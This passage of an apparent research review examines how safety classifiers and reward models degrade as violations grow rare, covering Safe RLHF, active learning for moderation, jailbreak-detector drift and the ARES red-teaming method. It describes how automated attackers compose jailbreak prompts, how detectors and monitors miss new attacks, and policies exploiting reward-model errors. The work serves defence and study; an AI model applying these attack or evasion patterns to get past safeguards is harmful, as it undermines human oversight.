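The 2023 Safe RLHF experiment comes closer to the full loop, because Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on fresh data in each of three rounds. They also trained a pooled cost model and a pooled reward model on balanced data from all three rounds. These were the accuracies on held-out data:

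| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Cost model, which answer is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Reward model, which answer is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |

In the first row, the cost model's error rate rose from 4.38% to 15.46% between the first and second rounds, just as the policy supplying its data became safer. This looks like the effect of the loop, but the comparison is only suggestive.

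The main problem is that each round's cost model was tested on different data, and the second round's test was probably harder. From that round on, the data included red-team prompts that researchers wrote to defeat the latest policy. One type of successful attack produced answers that were partly a refusal and partly harmful, which are harder to classify than a plain refusal or a plain set of instructions. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round policy declined to answer, suggested some weapons and then declined again.

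Dai and colleagues also changed the cost model's training from the second round on, adding a loss term that discourages extreme scores. A classifier's accuracy can also change when the test has a different mix of harmful and harmless answers, even if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes as before.

The rest of the table gives little support for a progressive decline. Safe/unsafe accuracy rose slightly in the third round, and the cost model's ability to rank answers by harm hardly changed. If a lack of violations had been the main cause of the lower accuracy, training on violations from every round should have helped. But the pooled cost model, which was trained that way, scored 85.83%, about the same as the models from rounds two and three. The comparison isn't exact because the pooled model's test also included first-round data, but it suggests that harder examples explain the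 lower accuracy.

The cost models also never trained on answers from the safest policy. The 2.45% figure describes the policy at the end of round three, but that round's cost model trained on answers from the previous policy. A fourth round would have been a better test of how scarce violations affect the cost model. A test for forgetting would need to run the third cost model on violations from the first round, and none of these figures comes from such a test.

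A later retest found a very different pattern of errors. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 test examples. The model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. A classifier that had seen too few violations would be expected to do the opposite and miss harmful answers. The result is also hard to reconcile with another study, in which a released version of the cost model passed 44% of the original policy's answers. A classifier with the retest's error rates would pass at most 9.4% of any similar set. The retest may have used a different version or cut-off.

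### Violations within a single training run

The other study, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), counts unsafe answers during training instead of comparing whole rounds. It shows that how fast violations disappear depends on the training method.

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones, a weakness Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C(y,x)$ with $\max\{C(y,x), 0\}$, so a safe answer counts as zero however low its cost. In the earlier example of 99 answers at −2 and one at +10, this raises the average from −1.88 to 0.1, so the penalty continues to act on the harmful answer. The penalty's weight never falls during training, although it has an upper limit.

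The researchers trained Alpaca-7B with both methods, starting from sets of prompts with different average costs, and repeated the training with five random seeds. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO. A team labelling one of these batches to train the next cost model would therefore find around 40 violations with Safe RLHF and only a handful with RePO.

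The cost model stayed frozen throughout, so these counts do not show whether that next cost model would be worse. The frozen model was also used to count violations, so the counts exclude any it missed.

Peng and colleagues also had the finished policies judged by GPT-4o, a separate language model. Turning their safety rates into rates of unsafe answers gives this comparison for Alpaca-7B:

| Training method | Unsafe according to the cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
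|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 56.01% | 76.26% |
| SACPO | 19.28% | 40.50% |
| Safe RLHF | 9.42% | 48.84% |
| RePO | 3.92% | 27.97% |

With RePO, the rate fell by a factor of 14 according to the cost model but by less than 3 according to GPT-4o. With Safe RLHF, the factors were about 6 and 1.6. The gap was smaller for SACPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of using reinforcement learning against a cost model. The cost model and GPT-4o ranked the safety of the Safe RLHF and SACPO policies in opposite order.

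Drift towards the cost model's mistakes would produce this pattern, because flagged violations would fall faster than true ones. But the two judges mostly evaluated answers to different prompts. The cost model scored answers to prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, while most of GPT-4o's prompts came from other collections, covering topics such as hate speech and physical safety. The policies may simply have learned less about those topics. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on the other collections because they suspected it would be inaccurate there. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, the cost model again showed larger improvements than GPT-4o did, but the two judges agreed on which method was safest.

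### Newer studies

The older Atari and Safe RLHF experiments used policies far weaker than current ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect by tracking a cost model's accuracy from round to round as violations became rarer and everything else stayed fixed. Several recent experiments test part of the problem, mostly with reward models for helpfulness or correctness.

The results on drift are mixed. Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem is one of the few cases where researchers measured a reward model's accuracy on the current policy's own actions, and that accuracy fell quickly. In their language-model experiments, they mainly measured the policy's quality, which was better when they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples than after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this was because each retraining also reset another network, which estimates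 future reward and needs time to become accurate. Retraining more often to keep up with drift may therefore harm other parts of training.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) is closer to the problem of classifying harm, because it measured whether the policy complied or refused when it should. Adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers after each pass of training made the policy improve faster than leaving the reward model unchanged. This fits the drift explanation, although faster policy improvement is only indirect evidence that the reward model was more accurate.

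The main counter-evidence comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor, who tested a frozen judge of maths answers that stayed slightly too cautious throughout training. The policy's answers grew longer, but the longer answers didn't earn higher scores, so the policy had not found the common exploit of padding. However, the pressure on the judge may have been weak. The policy learned by comparing eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Such groups provided almost no training signal, so they did little to train the policy to exploit the judge's mistakes.

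Retraining can also fail when every new label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied a policy whose outputs supplied the data for retraining its reward model. In a toy problem, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true reward peaked at a single location. The reward model was trained on 50 recent examples, and five new ones were added at each step, so the whole set was replaced in about ten steps. Under standard training, the policy approached the peak, then drifted away as it exploited the reward model's errors.

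They argue that standard training ignores how the policy's answers will change the next reward model. Let $r_\phi(y)$ be the predicted reward of an answer $y$, and $U(y)$ its true value. Their simplified correction adds a multiple of

$$-\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\rVert^2$$

to the reward. The first factor is the amount by which the reward model overrates the answer. The second measures how strongly training on the answer would change its own score. An overrated answer therefore loses reward, and it loses most when one more label could easily have corrected its score. The true value is usually unknown, so a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update.

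With the correction, the toy policy reached the peak. In a test with a small language model, the version that used true preferences won 63.22% of decided comparisons against standard training, and the version without them won 54.63%. These results show that the policy's answers improved, but they don't directly show how accurate the reward model was.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that the toy failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and that a larger reward model helped considerably. This matches the theory that drift is damaging when the classifier can only approximate the rule. The language-model test trained only the final layer of the reward model, which may have made the problem worse than it would be in practice. Retraining had better results in the simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), where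 overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, with gains levelling off after three.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* comes closest to studying the scarcity of violations itself. Its datasets contained either no violations or at most 100 unsafe steps. The paper describes a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The recording then ends in a state that looks safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operators hadn't stopped it. A method that treats every recorded state as safe doesn't learn that such states are dangerous.

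Adding simulated violations improved safety by more than 400% when the original data contained only safe examples, which is good evidence that a lack of violations can reduce safety. But the method also used a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a cost function, so some of the benefit came from this extra knowledge. The dataset was also fixed, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a policy's own improvement causes the shortage. The robot's operators could have avoided part of the problem by recording each intervention as a violation, as Saunders and colleagues did in Atari, where their Blocker learned from catastrophes that the human overseer had prevented.

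Even a study that tracked accuracy over many rounds could miss one kind of failure. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a cost model can classify every example correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose a robot makes ten trips. On nine, the true cost is 1 below the limit, and on the tenth it is 20 above, because one collision led to several more. The true average is 1.1 above the limit. A cost model that scores the nine safe trips at −1 and the bad one at +3 labels all ten correctly, but its average is −0.6, so training treats the policy as safe.

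Li and colleagues argue that the standard loss tends to cause this error because it teaches the cost model which trips are worse, but not how much worse. They change the loss for an unsafe trip from $-\log\sigma(C)$ to $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a positive margin. For an unsafe trip with a score of $C = 1$, the standard loss is about 0.31 and the loss with $\delta = 2$ is about 1.31, so training with the margin pushes the score up harder. They prove that this gives unsafe trips higher costs than the standard loss would after the same number of training steps, but not that the resulting average is correct.

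They first train the cost model on existing data, then update it with newly labelled trips as the policy learns, which is close to the loop in Safe RLHF. The error they describe could also become harder to detect as a policy improves. When violations are rare, the true average cost may depend on a few very high-cost trips, and a small labelled sample may contain none of them.

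## How do deployed services find rare violations in live traffic?

A popular service handles so much text that even very rare violations appear in it, but people can't read it all. Active learning uses the current classifier to choose what they read, picking the unlabelled examples whose labels should improve the classifier most.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier this way. The classifier scores text in eight categories, including self-harm, harassment, and hate that involves threats or calls for violence. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included threatening hate. To collect 100 examples of threatening hate at that rate, a team labelling prompts in the order they arrived would have to read about 590,000.

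### Three streams of items to label

In each round, OpenAI drew a large random sample of its traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier. It then selected three groups of items for labelling. It chose the first at random, regardless of score, which kept part of the training data in line with real traffic. It drew the second from items that scored above a threshold in each category. The third contained the items with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

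The high-score stream collects violations that resemble known ones, along with harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. The uncertainty stream collects borderline cases, and a short calculation shows why they are worth a reviewer's time. Suppose the classifier gives an item the probability $p$ of being a violation, and a reviewer then supplies the label $y$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With the usual training loss, that label pushes the item's log-odds by an amount proportional to $|p-y|$. If the scores are calibrated, the expected push is

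$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is 0.5 for an item scored at 0.5 but only about 0.02 for an item scored at 0.01, because the second item's label will almost certainly match the classifier's prediction.

Before labelling, OpenAI pooled the three streams and rebalanced them by metadata so that no single source of traffic would crowd out the others. Each group got a weight proportional to the square root of its size. Suppose 9,900 of the selected items came from one large customer and 100 from a small one. If items were sampled in proportion to group size, the small customer would supply 1% of those to be labelled. With square-root weights of 99.5 and 10, it supplies about 9%.

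### How much labelling this saves

Markov and colleagues compared the method with purely random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 items of production traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. The shares below are from the experiment, and the label counts are calculated from them.

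| Category | Violations among random items | Violations among actively chosen items | Labels per 100 violations, random | Labels per 100 violations, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 6,700 | 390 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 18,200 | 1,560 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 40,000 | 2,340 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 111,000 | 5,400 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 333,000 | 14,900 |

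Active selection raised the yield by a factor of 10 to 22 across all eight categories. The factor of 22, for threatening hate, is the least certain. If the rates come from the roughly 6,000 items labelled in each version, active selection found about 40 examples and random selection found about two. One more example in the random sample would have cut the factor to about 13. Even so, 40 examples are far more useful to a classifier than two.

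The classifiers trained on the chosen items also improved more in every category. The researchers measured improvement by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, and reported gains of up to tenfold for rare categories. Their validation set had about 5,500 items of production traffic. If they drew these at random, only about two were threatening hate, which would make gains for the rarest categories hard to measure precisely.

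In another experiment, they found that adding labelled production traffic to the training data improved the classifier. Public datasets mostly contain short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas the texts in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public and 69,000 synthetic examples scored 0.086 on the same measure for self-harm. Adding 60,000 labelled production items raised this to 0.621, and raised the score for threatening hate from 0.570 to 0.851.

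Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless item in 1,000 as threatening hate, 10,000 random items would yield about ten false examples and only three true ones. The same number of actively chosen items would yield about ten false examples and 67 true ones. OpenAI looked for such mistakes by splitting its training data in half, training a classifier on each half and using it to score the other. Staff checked a portion of the items where the score and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, reviewers relabelled all the disputed items.

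### Violations that score as harmless

The calculation that favours uncertain items assumes calibrated scores, but a classifier's scores are not calibrated in its blind spots. If an item scored at 0.01 turns out to be a violation, its label gives a push of 0.99, almost twice what an item scored at 0.5 can give. Of OpenAI's three streams, only the random one can select such an item, because the other two select items with high or uncertain scores.

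The random stream will rarely catch violations that the classifier scores close to zero. If a pool of 500,000 items contains 100 such violations, and a third of the 2,000 labels in each round go to the random stream, labellers would expect to see 0.13 of them per round, or about one every seven or eight rounds. The random stream can therefore reveal a common blind spot fairly soon, but it may miss a rare one for a long time.

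Once someone has found a single example, a team can search for others like it. Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *SIMILAR*, point out that standard active learning may select very few items from rare classes, so the classifier stays poor at them. They start from a small set $Q$ of known rare examples and choose the batch $A$ that scores highest on a measure of shared information. One of their measures is

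$$I(A;Q) = \sum_{i \in Q} \max_{j \in A} S_{ij} + \sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in Q} S_{ij},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$. The first sum is large if every known example has a close match in the batch, and the second if every item in the batch resembles some known example.

Suppose there are two known violations, a threat and a slur. Two candidate items each have a similarity of 0.9 to the threat and 0.1 to the slur, and a third has 0.8 to the slur and 0.1 to the threat. A batch of the two threat-like items scores 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8. A batch with one of each kind scores 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so the method selects the more varied batch. In image-recognition tests with rare classes, the method beat existing ones by as much as 5% to 18%.

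Google uses a related method for ads. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for ads that become offensive only next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old. Google links ads in a graph if their images or landing pages are similar, then spreads the "offensive" label from known cases to their neighbours. This can find ads that reuse an offensive image with different wording. Ads that pass a threshold become starting points for finding borderline cases.

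When a team has no known examples of a rare harm, it can label examples from different parts of the data. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, grouped about 11,000 Reddit posts into clusters and labelled the most uncertain posts in each. Among 100 posts chosen this way, five concerned non-medical emergencies, the rarest category. Choosing the most uncertain posts overall found four, random selection found two, and choosing posts only to represent the whole collection found none. The differences are too small to rank the methods, but they fit the idea that a sample chosen to represent ordinary traffic will contain few rare cases.

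A second classifier can also find violations that the first confidently misses, provided the two make different errors. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* describes how researchers found thousands of ads that had passed Google's checks, including some with fake virus warnings. Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, reports on what appears to be the same study and writes that the researchers ran 188,000 ads through Gemma, an openly available Google model. A second classifier trained on the same data as the first would be less useful, because both would probably miss many of the same violations.

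### What the traffic does not contain

A selection rule can only find violations that are in the pool. In OpenAI's experiment, a pool of 500,000 items at a prevalence of 0.03% would contain about 150 examples of threatening hate. Active selection found about 13 a round, which left many more to find. If prevalence fell a hundredfold, the same pool would contain only one or two.

A service can compensate by scoring a larger pool. To get back to 150 examples, it would have to score 50 million items, which takes computing time but no extra labelling. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, a person had to watch every frame. Google's ad system handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day, and its classifier still removes roughly one in 10,000 after earlier filters have caught the plainer violations. If that rate applies to all the traffic, the classifier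 removes about ten million pairs a day.

A policy that learns to refuse harmful requests produces fewer harmful answers, so a classifier for answers has far fewer violations to find in live traffic. But people can still send harmful requests, so a classifier for prompts still has most of its violations to find.

A team that samples only the content that reached users may also find few violations, because the filter has already removed them. Kumar and colleagues sample both the ads that Google showed and the ones its filters rejected, to avoid the one-sided labels and forgetting described earlier.

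### How quickly classifiers age

Live traffic changes even if nobody retrains the policy, and a safer policy can speed up the change, because people look for new jailbreaks when models are trained to refuse the known ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a jailbreak detector on the first month. When they left its weights fixed, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

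The harmless prompts came from real users, but the researchers simulated most of the jailbreak timeline. For each day, they drew ten prompts from 76 jailbreaks on a public website, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote counts, and attached a different harmful request to each. The drift therefore reflects changing popularity on one website rather than measured use. The researchers also assumed that attackers knew nothing about the detector. Attackers who could test their prompts against it would probably make it outdated faster.

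Hate-speech classifiers also become less accurate as slang, targets and topics change. *HALTT* (2026), a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 that consistently found sharp drops in accuracy on data far from a classifier's training period. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on text from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at recognising hateful items in later text and better at recognising harmless ones, with large swings from year to year. Versions of one model given more training on examples written to fool the classifier did worse over time than the version given the least. The best performer was GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model.

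Aggregate measures can miss a classifier's decline. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. A general measure of change in the text stayed well below its alarm level, and the average toxicity score and the share of comments flagged barely moved. Yet missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments, while attacks on identity groups became more common. Google monitors the rolling average of its ad classifier's scores for drift, and a similar alarm would not have gone off here. Google also has a larger model rescore samples of live traffic.

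Classifiers age at different rates. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports a much faster decline in a classifier that predicted which questions would attract engagement on the Stack Exchange forums. Within a year, the chance that it scored a random positive example above a random negative one fell from 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every three months kept it far steadier. Popularity on a forum isn't harm, and it probably changes faster than the meaning of a threat, but the comparison still suggests that a retraining schedule has to depend on what is being classified, because one that suits one category may be much too slow for another.

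### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Retraining normally needs new labels, but Piet and colleagues found that they could retrain their detector on labels it had produced itself. Each week, the latest version labelled all the new prompts. The researchers treated those labels as correct and retrained the detector on everything collected so far. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

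This works if new attacks resemble recent ones. Suppose, for example, that the typical jailbreak moves one step further from the original wording each week, and the detector recognises anything within three steps of a jailbreak it has trained on. With weekly retraining, each new version is only one step from the last, so the detector always recognises it.

When retrained every four weeks, the detector catches the jailbreaks of the first three weeks but labels those of the fourth harmless. It so starts the second period a step behind, catches only two weeks of jailbreaks, and falls further behind with each retraining. From the thirteenth week on, it misses everything. It misses a completely new attack from the start, because the attack is more than three steps from anything known. Retraining then reinforces the error, since the detector learns from its own labels that the attack is harmless.

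The experiments follow this pattern. The table shows recall under different conditions, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in the first row and 0.3% in the others.

| Human-labelled starting data | Retraining | Recall, never retrained | Recall, own labels | Recall, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
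| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With only a week of starting data, the detector's own labels were less reliable, and waiting longer between updates removed the remaining benefit. Correct labels kept recall high throughout, so the problem was the detector's labels rather than the retraining. Most of these comparisons are single runs, so the small differences are uncertain.

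Self-labelling also reverses the advice to concentrate on uncertain items. When the researchers retrained the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least confident about, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.8%, compared with 99.8% after retraining on all the prompts and 98.0% without retraining. Uncertain items are valuable when a person labels them because the classifier often gets them wrong, which also makes its own labels for them unreliable.

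Rare violations are a further obstacle, which this dataset largely hides because about 17% of its prompts are jailbreaks. At that prevalence, with 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, more than 99% of the prompts that the detector labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only half would be, so a detector retrained on those labels would learn from as many false jailbreaks as true ones. Self-labelling may therefore become less reliable as a safer policy makes violations rarer, unless people check the flagged items first.

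### Recognising an attack by its effect

Piet and colleagues added a second method for attacks unlike any in the training data. Their monitor relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak makes a policy answer many kinds of harmful request. It begins with exchanges where a moderation classifier has judged the policy's answer harmful. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the particular request. The monitor then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and tries the resulting prompts on a small language model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

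Counting categories of harmful answers helps rule out false alarms. A long prompt written for one purpose may produce the same kind of harmful answer whatever request it is combined with, but those answers count as only one category.

On the 2023 data, the monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. It did better than the detector on two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

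The two methods also make different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks the detector missed, 57% produced a harmful answer, and the monitor could catch three-quarters of those. The researchers suggest that analysts could use the monitor to find new kinds of attack and add examples of them to the detector's training data. That would provide the correct labels that self-training lacks.

The monitor still depends on a harm classifier to recognise harmful answers, so it can miss the same ones the classifier misses. It also ignores failed attacks. This matters little for safety, but it means the monitor will have few examples to pass on if the policy resists nearly all attacks.

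### Language models as labellers

Google said in its 2023 ad safety report that its older systems needed "hundreds of thousands, if not millions of examples" of violating content (quoted in 9to5Google's *Google on how LLMs compare to ML systems for ads safety*). Language models can apply written content rules with far fewer examples, but running one on every ad costs too much. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped similar Google ads into clusters and had a language model review one ad from each.

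Google Research (August 2025) published a method that saves experts' time. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (blogger joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the steps. A language model given few or no examples labels a large pool of items. Clustering then finds where items labelled as violations overlap with those labelled harmless, and experts label only these confusing cases. The team trains the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process. In Google's tests, this took about 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds. The method reduced the training data by a factor of up to 10,000, and the model performed as well as before or better.

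Google tracked progress with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when violations are rare. Suppose a model and an expert each mark 1% of items as violations but never the same ones. They agree on 98% of items, but kappa is about −0.01, which is no better than chance.

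The method looks for confusion, so it shares the weakness of uncertainty sampling. If the language model labels a whole cluster of violations as harmless, there is no overlap, and the experts never see those violations.

Kumar and colleagues use a language model to produce labels on a much larger scale. People labelled several thousand of the borderline examples from the ad graph, and Google used these to help train a version of its Gemini model as a "teacher". The teacher then labelled billions of examples to train a small "student" model that is fast enough to check live ads. In a test on live traffic, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous classifier, at the same false-positive rate.

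Another Gemini model judged that test. When it disagreed with experts on difficult cases, a panel sided with the model more often. Kumar and colleagues designed the judge differently from the teacher to reduce shared blind spots. Both still come from the same family of models, so the test would not count a violation that both miss as an error by the student.

Smaller projects can replace human labellers entirely with a language model. In *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025), GPT labelled 50 starting examples and then the five most uncertain examples in each round. On a set of toxic comments, performance began to level off after 19 rounds, or about 145 labels. This makes each label cheaper, but violations remain just as rare in the traffic, and the small classifier trained on these labels can learn the language model's mistakes.

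Even with perfect labels, a team must decide which examples to train on. Xin and colleagues updated their comment classifier with 800 recent examples, mostly ones it had got wrong or was likely to get wrong, and recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. A random but balanced set of 800 gave 85.0%, but the two results may not be comparable. The share of comments that are toxic but missed should equal prevalence multiplied by one minus recall. By that formula, half the test comments were toxic in the results for the chosen examples, but only a third were in those for the random set, so the two models may not have been tested on the same data. The method also relied on knowing the true labels in advance. More than a third of the 800 places were for toxic comments that the classifier had given low scores, and a service has trouble finding these confident misses in live traffic.

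Services can look for rare violations without true labels by comparing the ratings of several models. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) has a committee of models rate images and keeps those on which the raters disagree with one another or with the classifier under test. If the raters still disagree after a round of debate, stronger models take over. This method can find violations that the classifier scores as harmless, provided the committee recognises them. Disagreement among the raters may also mean that the content rules are unclear, in which case clarifying the rules will help more than adding another label.

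## Can red-teaming supply the violations the policy no longer makes?

Active learning can only choose among examples that users and the policy have already produced. Red-teaming creates new ones by trying to make the system fail. A red team can look for prompts that lead the policy to give harmful answers, or for answers that the classifier misjudges, whether or not the policy would ever give them.

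Most red-teaming targets the policy, and the violations it finds may do little to improve the classifier. Training on a violation that the classifier already gives a high score improves it very little, however hard that violation was to elicit from the policy.

### Three kinds of failure

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, test both targets at once. Their policy trains against a reward model, which should score a safe answer above a harmful one and so does the work of a harm classifier. Each attack can end in one of four ways:

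| | Policy answers safely | Policy answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model gives harmful answers a low score | No failure | The policy fails alone |
| Reward model gives harmful answers a high score | The reward model fails alone | Both fail |

The worst case is when the policy and the reward model both fail, because training then rewards the harmful answer and nothing in the system corrects it. But a safer policy makes it harder to notice when only the reward model fails, because if the policy refuses a request, ordinary training never produces the harmful answer that would reveal the mistake. The mistake does no damage until a later update leads the policy to give that answer, and then training reinforces it.

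### How ARES searches for failures

A separate language model called the "Safety Mentor", with its refusals removed, writes the attacks. It builds each prompt from four parts: a harmful topic, a persona for the person asking, a task such as writing a guide, and a tactic that makes the request look legitimate. The parts come from fixed lists, so the system can track which ones work.

Along with each prompt, the mentor writes one harmful answer and one safe answer. The reward model scores both, so it is tested even if the policy would refuse the prompt. The policy also answers the prompt, and another language model, the judge, rates that answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (the most serious harm).

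Before these tests, a filter built on ShieldGemma discards prompts it classifies as harmless. ShieldGemma covers only a few types of harm, so the filter may discard some attacks on other topics before they reach the policy or the reward model.

For the first 500 rounds, the mentor picks parts at random. After that, each success makes its parts more likely to come up again. If a part has weight $w$, its new weight is

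$$w' = \min\!\Big(w\,\big(1 + 0.2\,\tfrac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min(\tfrac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1)\big),\; 0.15\Big).$$

Here $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's rating and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. Suppose a part has a weight of 0.05. If the judge rates the policy's answer 5 and the reward model's score is 40, the weight rises to 0.07. If the policy refuses but the reward model's score is still 40, the weight rises to 0.06, so fooling the reward model counts even without a violation. The system then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It also raises the weight of the part's whole category so that the mentor tries related parts. The limit of 0.15 keeps one successful part from crowding out the rest.

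Choosing attacks adaptively made the data more useful for repairing the policy. After repair with adaptively chosen attacks, the policy answered safely on 97% of the prompts in StrongReject and 95% in HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, compared with 91% and 88% after repair with uniformly chosen attacks.

### Repairing the reward model first

Repair starts with the reward model, which trains on the cases it got wrong, mixed with general examples of helpful answers and examples that discourage needless refusals. The policy then trains on the prompts it answered harmfully, using rewards from the repaired reward model.

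Liang and colleagues argue that the reward model should be repaired before the policy, because otherwise it would keep rewarding some of the answers the policy needs to unlearn. They didn't test the reverse order, but they repaired the policy alone, using 3,000 attack prompts and the original reward model. That policy was safe on 86% of HarmBench. Repairing both models with 2,000 samples gave 91%, so fixing the reward model seems to have helped more than the extra data.

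The main comparison was with PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset of 10,800 pairs of answers. The policy was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the repair followed the same two stages in both cases. The first four rows show the share of answers that the judge rated completely safe:

| Test | Before safety training | General dataset, 10,800 pairs | ARES, 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
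| StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 7% | 9% | 10% |

ARES did better even on test prompts from the general dataset. It also made the policy slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Similar judges guided the search for attacks and scored the results, so a kind of harm that they overlook would be missing from both the attacks and the scores.

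Tests of the reward model are more direct evidence that red-teaming can improve a classifier. Its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6% on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and from 78.7% to 94.8% on that test's hardest set of harmful requests. Its accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer fell only from 95.2% to 93.4%, which suggests that it did not simply learn to prefer refusals.

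### The shortage comes back

Liang and colleagues then attacked the repaired system again, and 4.3% of attempts exposed a weakness, down from 63.5% in the first search.

At that rate, collecting another 4,000 weaknesses would take about 93,000 attempts, compared with 6,300 the first time. The first search took nine hours on eight GPUs, so the second would take about five and a half days at the same speed. But the method stops after 15,000 attempts, by which point it would have found about 645 weaknesses.

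The labelling problem from the Atari experiments recurs here, because each successful repair removes the examples needed for the next one. But the search is now automated, and five days of computing is a much smaller obstacle than 110 days of a person watching Pong.

Liang and colleagues reply that most of the remaining failures are ambiguous. They say these often involve complex reasoning or requests where people could disagree about what counts as harm, and that trying to eliminate them would make the policy refuse too much. If so, the shortage of violations may not matter much, since more examples can't settle a question that the content rules leave open.

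The evidence for this is thin. It comes from reading the leftover cases, without a count of how many were ambiguous. Three human researchers checked the judge and agreed with 96% of its "unsafe" labels, but the 100 answers they checked came from the discovery phase and weren't chosen to test borderline cases.

The second search also used the same kind of attacker with the same lists of parts. A low success rate could mean that few clear weaknesses remain, or only that the repaired system resists this attacker. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their search covers single text prompts and may miss long conversations.

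### Training the attacker as well

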